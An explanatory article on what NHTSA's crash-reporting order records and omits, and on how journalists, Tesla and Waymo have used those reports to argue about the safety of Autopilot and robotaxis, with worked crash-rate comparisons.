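# Independent analyses of NHTSA crash reports on Tesla Autopilot and robotaxis

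## What do NHTSA's crash reports contain, and what do they leave out?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. Since 2021 it has required carmakers and operators of self-driving fleets to report certain crashes that involve driver-assistance or self-driving systems, and it publishes the reports with some details removed. Journalists and Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market in paid robotaxi rides, have both used the reports for purposes NHTSA did not design them for. Journalists have counted them to argue that Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, is dangerous. Waymo has used its crash rate per mile to argue that its driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

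The requirement covers two kinds of system, which NHTSA defines using the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of automation. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver must supervise constantly. Millions of privately owned cars have it. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving under set conditions. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the level of Waymo's robotaxis, no human needs to be ready to take over, though the system may work only in certain places, weather or hours. A prototype counts as an automated driving system if the company intends it to become one, even with a safety operator on board.

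NHTSA wanted the reports in order to find defects. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which created the requirement, lists the dangers the agency had in mind. For Level 2 driver assistance, these include the unusual division of labour between car and driver, since a driver may rely on the system too much. For automated driving systems, they include faulty sensors, bad decisions by software, and updates that change a car's behaviour after its sale. The agency's older reporting rules were of little use for finding such problems. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing on the order's renewal, manufacturers sent those older reports only once a quarter, only where someone had already alleged a defect, and without identifying the cars that had such systems. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the same renewal, calls the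 order an "early-warning mechanism" and says the agency does not currently intend the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

### Which crashes companies must report

The manufacturers, developers and operators named in NHTSA's order, 106 of them in May 2026, must file the reports. Individual drivers, independent dealers and government bodies do not have to. A named company that fails to report faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

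The order covers a crash if the system was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a crash is still covered if the driver takes the wheel two seconds before impact. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on as use.

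"Crash" is also defined broadly, as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that touches nothing still counts as involved if it contributed to someone else's collision, for instance by braking sharply. Crashes are reportable regardless of fault, so a report alone is not evidence that the system caused the crash.

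NHTSA requires companies to report less serious crashes for automated driving systems than for driver-assistance systems. For both, companies must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user", meaning anyone who isn't in a vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The injured person or the air bag may be in any of the vehicles involved. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away, and many that cause no more than a dent.

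The difference in thresholds has a large effect on the totals. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year and about 5,400 for automated driving systems, although there are far more Level 2 cars. About 2,600 of the 5,400 are lesser crashes that a maker of Level 2 cars would not have to report, so the two totals rest on different definitions of a reportable crash.

### What changed in June 2025

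NHTSA has amended the order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and changed both thresholds. The table compares it with the 2023 rules.

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2, 2023 rules | Level 2, since 16 June 2025 | Automated driving system, 2023 rules | Automated driving system, since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or a person taken to hospital | Report within 1 day | Within 5 days | Within 1 day | Within 5 days |
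| Vulnerable road user | If involved, within 1 day | If struck, within 5 days | If involved, within 1 day | If struck, within 5 days |
| Air bag deployment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Within 5 days | No report | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Lesser damage only | No report | No report | Monthly, every crash | Monthly, some crashes |

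For Level 2 driver assistance, the important loss is the tow-away crash. In May 2025, a crash had to be reported if a car was towed away, even if no air bag deployed and nobody went to hospital. By July, a tow alone was no longer enough, because the order now applies the tow-away rule only to automated driving systems. The change is easy to miss, and Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes the rule as unchanged.

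For automated driving systems, the data now leave out some of the least serious crashes. A company must still report a crash with only property damage if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. Below that sum, it must report only if its car was the sole vehicle in the crash or struck another vehicle or object. Sidley points out that the data therefore no longer include crashes in which another vehicle hits an automated car, causing little damage and no other serious result. NHTSA excluded these crashes because it had found that reports of minor bumps, many of them to stationary cars, seldom helped its investigations. Since the excluded crashes are mostly ones in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi, the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi does the striking will tend to rise even if its driving stays the same.

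The amendment also reduced reporting requirements in ways that affect crash counts. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required each company to report a crash even if another company had already reported it, and to file every month even if it had no crashes to report. Now one company's report is generally enough, and companies don't have to file for months without a crash.

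For these reasons, the monthly totals from 2021 to 2026 have a break at June 2025, and a fall at that point may reflect only the change in rules. NHTSA keeps the older files in a separate archive. In those files, companies sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse, as the agency acknowledges on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. An analyst who wants one long series has to restrict it to outcomes that both versions of the order cover on the same terms, such as air bag deployments, then remove the duplicates and check the labels.

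### The order's renewal

The amended order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must also approve its demand for information under the Paperwork Reduction Act. OMB last approved it in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it was asking OMB for another three years. It had received fourteen comments, most of which supported an extension and many of which proposed changes, and it decided to leave the order unchanged.

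When the order was still due to expire in April 2026, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a bulletin from the law firm Honigman, reported that the agency would propose a permanent rule that November. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA said it was still planning the rule.

In July 2026, NHTSA was planning a separate rule for autonomous vehicles. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said in an interview carried by Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that officials want to set standards for how the vehicles behave on the road, with tests to measure that behavior, before President Trump's term ends. The plans followed incidents in which Waymo cars drove into construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. Companies would still report crashes under the order.

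### Gaps in the data

Each published record lists the company, the car's make, model and year, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the car hit, the worst injury and whether police investigated. It also includes a narrative, the company's free-text account of what happened. NHTSA withholds the exact day and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

The largest omission is mileage. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports don't show how much driving produced the crashes. Commenters on the renewal asked NHTSA to collect mileage. It refused, saying that this would change the programme's focus and add to its burden, and that investigators can request mileage once they have opened a case. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but everyone else has to get the mileage from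 another source, usually the company under study.

Each row in the files is a report, and one crash can have several. A company files an updated report when it learns something new, and two companies with different information may each report the same crash. NHTSA adds an identifier that links these reports, but it can be missing or wrong if a company enters a vehicle number incorrectly. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, cleaned the data before using them.

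The reports are also the companies' own accounts. A company must report what it hears, even if it hasn't verified the information or disagrees with it, and it doesn't have to seek more details afterwards. Early reports therefore often leave injuries or road conditions unknown. Some commenters wanted independent verification, but NHTSA replied that this would delay the reports, which are useful because they arrive while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA also said it already checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies may have left out.

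Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the system's version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. The narrative matters most, because the coded fields seldom explain how a crash unfolded. Tesla's use of this exemption led The Washington Post to sue for the missing information. In its response to the renewal, *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

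The flaw that probably most damages comparisons between carmakers is that they learn of crashes in different ways. A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, which can come from any source, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper. Some manufacturers receive data from their cars by radio almost at once, while others wait for an owner to get in touch, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other, in Philadelphia, a month later when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars remotely, but had not designed that process to send back information on crashes.

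If a large manufacturer could miss two fatal crashes for weeks, it must sometimes never learn of less serious ones. As NHTSA warns, a carmaker with excellent remote data will therefore report more crashes than a rival with poorer data whose cars crash just as often. The problem is much smaller for robotaxis, whose operators run the cars themselves and record nearly everything.

### From a count to a rate

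Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use NHTSA's files to illustrate a general mistake, which is reading data collected for monitoring as if they were designed for comparison. A raw crash count depends on how well a system drives, how much it drives and where. Separating these factors requires a measure of exposure, the amount of driving in which crashes could have happened, usually in miles. The crash rate is then the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles driven.

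A list of crash counts can make the safer of two fleets look much worse if it leaves out miles driven. In a hypothetical example, two robotaxi fleets record every crash, however small. The first has 100 crashes in 50 million miles, and the second has 20 in 5 million miles. The first fleet has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 4.

Judging whether either fleet is safe enough requires a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers. The benchmark should come from similar roads and conditions, since motorway miles and city miles carry different risks. It should also use the same unit as the automated system's rate. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, so an analyst who counts crashes per mile for people and crashed vehicles per mile for robotaxis will get a faulty comparison.

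The reporting threshold is the biggest problem when comparing robotaxis with human drivers, because the Standing General Order doesn't cover human drivers. Their crashes are recorded mainly through police reports, and the US government estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Two drivers who scrape bumpers in a car park may swap details or just drive off, but a robotaxi's operator has the same scrape on camera and may have to report it to NHTSA, depending on the damage and who hit whom.

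Suppose police records in the fleets' city show that human drivers have 3 crashes per million miles. The second fleet, at 4, looks a third worse than people. But if police hear of only half of human crashes, the true human rate is 6, and the same fleet is a third better. The correction is an estimate, since nobody keeps a register of unreported crashes. Too large a correction makes the robotaxi look safer than it is by comparison, and omitting it makes the robotaxi look more dangerous. Comparing only serious crashes reduces the problem, because fewer of those go unrecorded. Serious crashes are rare, however, and Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in the most severe outcomes can take hundreds of millions of miles.

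## What do counts of Tesla crashes show?

The best-known count of Tesla crashes in NHTSA's files is "17 fatalities, 736 crashes", by Faiz Siddiqui and Jeremy Merrill, which The Washington Post published in June 2023. They counted 736 US crashes since 2019 involving Teslas on Autopilot. Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Autopilot Behind More Crashes* reports that at least 17 of these were fatal, 11 of them since May 2022. A similar count a year earlier had come to fewer than 300 crashes.

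The Post wrote that crashes had surged over four years. It suggested that decisions by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had contributed, including removing radar sensors and releasing Full Self-Driving more widely. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that extends Autopilot's functions to city streets. The Post labels its total as Autopilot crashes, but NHTSA's files don't always show which of the two systems was on.

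### How much did crashes rise?

The count starts in 2019, although companies began reporting only in the summer of 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting* (2021), an early text of the order, bases reporting on when a company learns of a crash, so a 2019 crash could enter the files if its victim sued in 2022. Such cases are rare. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), the agency's first tally, covered 392 crashes reported by 15 May 2022, and only 25 of them happened before July 2021 or had no date. The low numbers for 2019 and 2020 are therefore a poor measure of how often Teslas crashed in those years, and a trend that starts from them exaggerates the growth in crashes.

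Comparing the totals also exaggerates the increase, because the later total covers about twice as many months of reporting. Tesla had 273 of the 392 crashes in the 2022 tally. CarAdvice's *Tesla's semi-autonomous driving tech killed 11 people in the US* counted 754 Tesla crashes in NHTSA's data up to mid-April 2023. The total nearly tripled, but crashes per month rose by about two-thirds, from about 26 in the first period to 44 afterwards.

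CarAdvice and the Post counted similar numbers of Tesla crashes, but CarAdvice counted more than twice as many for other carmakers. The Post attributed 736 of 807 crashes to Tesla, or 91%, and CarAdvice attributed 754 of 916, or 82%. Most of the difference must come from Honda, which had 108 crashes in CarAdvice's count but at most 23 in the Post's, where Subaru ranked second to Tesla with 23. The Post may have dropped crashes in which nobody had confirmed that the system was on, though that is a guess.

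The comparison of deaths also needs care. The Post compared its 17 fatal crashes with the three deaths that the authorities had "definitively linked" to Autopilot in June 2022. In the Post's data, 11 of the 17 crashes happened after May 2022 and six happened earlier, which is twice the number in the June tally. Deaths did increase, but the increase was concentrated in a short period. Ten people died in crashes involving Teslas during four months of 2022, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2022).

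### Were the crashes unusually severe?

The Post acknowledged that Tesla had more reported crashes than other carmakers probably because its systems were more widely used. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the paper that researchers needed to know whether the crashes were worse or people were just driving many more miles on Autopilot. Full Self-Driving alone had reached about 400,000 cars by early 2023.

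Tesla also learns through remote data of crashes that its rivals miss, but it does not learn of every crash this way. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a technical summary of the agency's Autopilot investigation, found that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes in which an air bag or similar device fires, and only if the antenna survives and there is a mobile signal. The agency concluded that these data did not fully account for the difference in crash reports between Tesla and other carmakers.

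Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, told the *Washington Post* that Tesla was having "more severe — and fatal — crashes than people in a normal data set". Higher mileage alone would not explain this, because it would increase crashes of every kind and leave the fatal share the same. George Mason University's *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot* (2023) adds that she thought the wider release of Full Self-Driving was a likely cause.

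In the Post's count, 17 of 736 crashes were fatal, or 2.3%. This share is hard to compare fairly with police records, which include many minor crashes, because NHTSA's Level 2 files leave most of those out. According to NHTSA, only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an air bag deployment. Counting only those crashes could raise the fatal share in police records as much as fivefold, with no change in how anyone drove. A fair test of Cummings's point would use crashes by human drivers that met the same reporting threshold, on roads with similar speeds. Injury data are also incomplete. In NHTSA's 2022 tally, companies had stated the severity of only 98 of the 392 crashes.

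Some commentators tried to supply the missing mileage. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla's 'Self-Driving' System Is Likely Involved in Fatal Crashes More Often*, divided the 17 fatal crashes by Musk's figure of 150 million miles driven with Full Self-Driving. He got 11.3 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a national rate of 1.35. But the mileage excludes ordinary Autopilot driving, so the calculation assumes that all 17 crashes involved Full Self-Driving.

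NHTSA later classed only one fatal crash up to August 2023 as a Full Self-Driving crash, though the system may have been on in some of the crashes the agency couldn't assess. With one death instead of 17, Cooper's method gives 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, half the national rate. The method can't settle whether the system is safer than average driving, because its result ranges from eight times as dangerous to twice as safe depending on how one classifies 17 crashes.

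### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA had far better information than the Post. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, they examined video, data logs and the cars' crash recorders. For the other 510, which NHTSA had received under the Standing General Order by August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, though they had video and logs for some.

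| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving crash | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
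| Total | 956 | 29 |

The agency based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups and set the other 489 aside. Nearly half of the alleged Autopilot crashes, including 13 of the 29 fatal ones, therefore supported a concern about Autopilot. The Post's count covers a different period, so these proportions don't apply to it exactly, but the agency would surely have set aside some of its 736 crashes too. Setting a crash aside did not rule out a fault in Tesla's software, since the 489 include the Full Self-Driving crashes and those with too little information.

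In 109 of the remaining head-on or front-end crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

NHTSA and the Post both examined a March 2023 crash in North Carolina in which a Tesla hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child. The authorities alleged that the driver had attached weights to the steering wheel so that Autopilot would register hands on it.

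NHTSA placed part of the responsibility on Tesla's design. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and stopped steering if they persisted, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Autopilot thus discouraged drivers from steering while doing too little to check that they were watching the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case in April 2024, calls the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. At the same time as it closed the case, NHTSA opened another to check whether the recall had worked.

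NHTSA could find a defect without knowing the mileage because it examined how the crashes happened and whether a better design could have prevented them. It did not find that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Drivers without any assistance also hit things they had five seconds to see, and the agency didn't measure how often.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla cites its own mileage data to answer that question. *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), Tesla's reply to a later Post article, reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022 and one per 1.40 million miles in Teslas without it. It gave a figure of one crash per 652,000 miles for the United States as a whole.

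Much of the sevenfold gap between Autopilot and the national average may come from different definitions of a crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla's rates typically count only crashes in which an air bag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device deploys. If the national figure covers all police-reported crashes, and air bags deploy in 18% of those, the comparable average is about one crash per 3.6 million miles, which would remove most of Autopilot's apparent advantage. This correction is rough because a belt tensioner can deploy without an air bag, and the national figure may count crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

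Road type also affects the comparison, because Tesla long recommended Autopilot for motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while the national average includes both. Tesla owners also differ in age from the average driver, and their cars are newer. Comparing Teslas using Autopilot with Teslas driven without it reduces the differences between vehicles, but not the difference in roads. Tesla published the ratios without the crash counts and mileage, so outsiders could not easily correct for these differences.

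Tesla's current safety reports, which cover Full Self-Driving, address some of these problems. They separate highways from other roads and compare serious crashes with a more similar group of crashes nationwide. Tesla now estimates the national rate from the number of vehicles in a government sample of police-reported collisions, in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, and the miles that all US vehicles drive.

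That estimate still has two weaknesses. The government sample doesn't separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla needs, so the company splits the national rate using the pattern for manually driven Teslas. Its "US average" for highways therefore depends partly on Tesla data. The national count also includes vehicles that drove away from a collision in which another vehicle needed a tow. Tesla might not count a major collision for one of its cars in the same position, because its measure depends largely on whether the car's air bags or other restraints fired.

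Tesla acknowledges that such assumptions could raise or lower the average, and puts more weight on comparing its own cars with and without Full Self-Driving. That comparison is better because it uses one fleet and one source of data, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on. If they leave it off in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, the manual miles will be harder than the assisted ones, even on the same type of road.

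Brad Munchen, a Tesla critic who writes the newsletter Motorhead, interprets the crash reports more harshly. His *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 950 air-bag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times the number a year earlier. The June 2025 change in the order can't explain the rise, because it did not affect the reporting of air-bag crashes. Munchen argues that mileage grew more slowly than crashes. But city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's reports, which would tend to increase crashes per mile even if the software had not changed.

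The newest months in NHTSA's files are also incomplete. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, found that one later release added 139 crashes to the total for May 2026. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was auditing the company because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes.

### What Tesla withholds

Tesla asks NHTSA to keep all three fields confidential that the order allows companies to withhold. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives.

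The Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the missing fields. The Drive reported that Tesla argued their release would harm it financially, because competitors could use them to judge how well its hardware and software worked. In 2026 a federal judge in Washington largely agreed. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge ruled that software and hardware versions and crash narratives were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the data on operating conditions would cause harm.

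The ruling leaves out software versions and crash narratives, which would be the most useful information for interpreting a count. Outsiders need the versions to tell whether an update made crashes more or less common, and they need the narratives to repeat the sorting that led NHTSA to set aside half the crashes in its investigation.

Journalists have recovered some of the detail by matching the reports with other records. According to Notebookcheck, The Wall Street Journal linked state crash reports to NHTSA's data and reconstructed 222 Tesla crashes, including 44 in which a car on Autopilot veered suddenly. Electrek has focused on fatal crashes. It takes the city, month, vehicle and time of a crash from Tesla's report and looks for a single local news story that fits. By 15 October 2026 it had matched nine crashes that police or newspapers had described without mentioning driver assistance.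 That November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further cases from an ongoing investigation.

Electrek started from Tesla's reports to NHTSA, so the agency already knew about most of these crashes, even though they were hidden from the public. Adding them to NHTSA's total would count them twice. Electrek learned of one fatal crash, in Vineland, New Jersey, from the news instead, and found no federal report of it until one appeared in NHTSA's next release.

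The matches are more useful as leads for investigators. In both Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, a Tesla with driver assistance on had stopped in a motorway traffic lane, where another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. The Teslas may have stopped because of a fault, or because their drivers fell ill or asleep. Electrek strongly criticises Tesla's secrecy, but it accepts that the company's large number of crashes is not necessarily a problem, because Tesla's cars probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's.

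### Estimates for Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee aboard as a safety monitor. Tesla reports these cars as automated driving systems, so the files include much smaller crashes than they do for Autopilot. Tesla does not publish its mileage as regularly as Waymo does, so outsiders have had to estimate it.

An estimate quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026) put the fleet at one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026. The mileage was an extrapolation from Tesla's earnings report, which showed about 700,000 paid miles through November. Paid miles exclude driving without passengers, but the crash reports include it, so the estimate probably overstates the crash rate. The estimate is also imprecise because it uses only 14 crashes. Even if the mileage were exact, a 95% confidence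 interval would run from roughly one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

For the first year, Tesla also withheld the narratives of these crashes. It released all 17 in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. A remote employee was driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, so the remote driver took over and steered it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers.

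Electrek (2026) later identified a third such crash, in Houston, and Munchen counts five. These crashes belong in a measure of the robotaxi service's safety, since the service needs people to rescue stuck cars, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the software drives. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote employees drive the cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

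Tesla began removing the safety monitors in January 2026. On an earnings call that July, its head of AI said the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Munchen found nine crashes of driverless Teslas in NHTSA's files for May to July. Both statements can be true if Tesla considered none of the nine serious enough to be notable, but a company can make almost any record look clean if it decides after the fact what counts as notable.

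Munchen counts 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor aboard and 24 without. One crash in each group sent someone to hospital. He puts the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million, which would mean one driverless crash per 83,000 miles, but he doesn't make clear where the mileage figure comes from.

He also argues that the robotaxis' record worsened in August and September, when they had 15 driverless crashes. But if the fleet had covered about 380,000 miles by late July and nearly 2 million by the end of September, as he estimates, its crash rate fell from about 24 per million miles to about 9. Crashes reported late could narrow that difference, and the two mileage figures may not be comparable, but the fleet was growing so fast that a rise in the number of crashes doesn't show that its driving got worse.

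In the latest count, Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes within two months of starting service. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), from an investigation opened in October after a complaint about speeding in school zones, estimates that Tesla has about 1,000 robotaxis, including Cybercabs. Again, neither figure shows how far the Cybercabs had driven.

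## How does Waymo calculate that its cars crash less often than human drivers?

Waymo regularly publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, which outsiders don't have for Tesla's robotaxis. Waymo's researchers divide the crashes the company reports to NHTSA by this mileage, then compare the resulting rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. Through June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, and Waymo's safety page lists their rate of injury crashes as 82% below the human benchmark.

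### How the comparison works

The researchers start with the crashes that Waymo reports under the Standing General Order and keep only those in driverless operation, because a safety operator in the driving seat makes it hard to separate what the software did from what the person did. They then remove crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car and those in which it was parked in a proper space, because police records don't count such vehicles as involved in a crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an early study by Waymo staff, began with 73 crashes and had 63 after leaving out parked cars. Keeping the parked cars would have made the comparison worse, since the human total doesn't include such crashes.

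Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the remaining crashes by its driverless miles. The human benchmark comes from state records of crashes reported to police and official estimates of how far people drove in the same counties. Both cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways.

The human benchmark counts vehicles involved in crashes, as Waymo's own rate does. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes instead would have lowered the national human rate from 3.3 to 1.9 per million miles.

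People also crash more often in the dense parts of a county, where robotaxis spend much of their time. Waymo therefore divides each area into small map cells and gives most weight to human crash rates in the cells where its own cars drive most. It can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low.

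Finally, Waymo corrects for unreported injury crashes, which the US government puts at 32% of the total, by dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68. It makes no such correction for air-bag or serious-injury crashes. The reduction is then:

1 − (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human-driven vehicles in crashes ÷ human miles)

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who said it was unfair to compare Waymo's cars with human driving in general because they had driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark and matching it, area by area, to where Waymo's cars drive deals with much of this objection. The benchmark can still include human miles on fast main roads within those areas.

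### Why minor crashes are harder to compare

Waymo's headline figures cover crashes that cause injuries or set off air bags, because the human rate for minor crashes is hard to establish. In their 7.1-million-mile study, Kusano and colleagues also tried to compare crashes of every severity, down to a scratch. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 16.5 such crashes per million miles. Police records, corrected for unreported crashes, gave a human rate of 10.5, which would make Waymo's rate 57% higher. But a study of ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment gave a human rate of 64.9 in the same city, which would make Waymo's rate about 75% lower.

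Neither human figure is reliable. The 64.9 figure is probably too high because the recording equipment also picked up events such as striking a kerb without damage. The 10.5 figure may be too low because California's police records contain unusually few damage-only crashes for each injury crash, and a national correction would not make up for that. The result also depends on whether very minor bumps are counted. In about half of Waymo's 63 crashes, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Without these crashes, Waymo's San Francisco rate fell to 8.0, below both human figures. Kusano and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about this category until there are better benchmarks.

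Injuries and air bag deployments are harder to overlook, and they mean nearly the same thing in both sets of records. The injury counts differ somewhat because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while the benchmark includes those in police reports. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report on each of its crashes and applies the same police severity scale to both sets of records.

### From 7.1 million to 271.3 million miles

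In December 2023, Waymo announced that its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark in 7.1 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of robotaxi and human crash types, cites the figures now accepted for the same miles, 80% and 55%.

The police-reported figure changed because Waymo's researchers revised the human benchmark from 4.85 to 4.68 crashed vehicles per million miles, while Waymo's own rate stayed at 2.1. The injury figure is more sensitive to individual crashes because it was originally based on only three Waymo crashes, or 0.41 per million miles, against a benchmark of 2.78. An 80% reduction from the revised benchmark of 2.80 implies a Waymo rate of 0.56, or four crashes, so one extra crash would account for the change. The original 95% confidence interval was much wider than this change, ranging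 from a reduction of about 51% to 98%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025, eight times as many as before, and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with injuries than human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an air bag deployment (76% to 98%). There were also statistically significant reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, in single-vehicle crashes and in secondary crashes. None of the eleven types showed a statistically significant increase. This was the first of these studies with enough miles to find a statistically significant reduction in serious injuries.

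The current figures on Waymo's safety page cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Rates are crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Benchmark corrected for unreported crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Yes |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | No |
| Air bag deployed in the Waymo car, or in the human-driven car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | No |
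| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | No |

Waymo's injury crash rate is 3.10 crashes per million miles below the human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 182. The difference is the 841 fewer crashes that Waymo advertises.

Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%, eight percentage points less than with the correction. The air-bag figures show a reduction of the same size without any correction.

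The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't obtain a police report before publication. If three of those crashes were in fact serious, the reduction would fall to 90%, which is still large.

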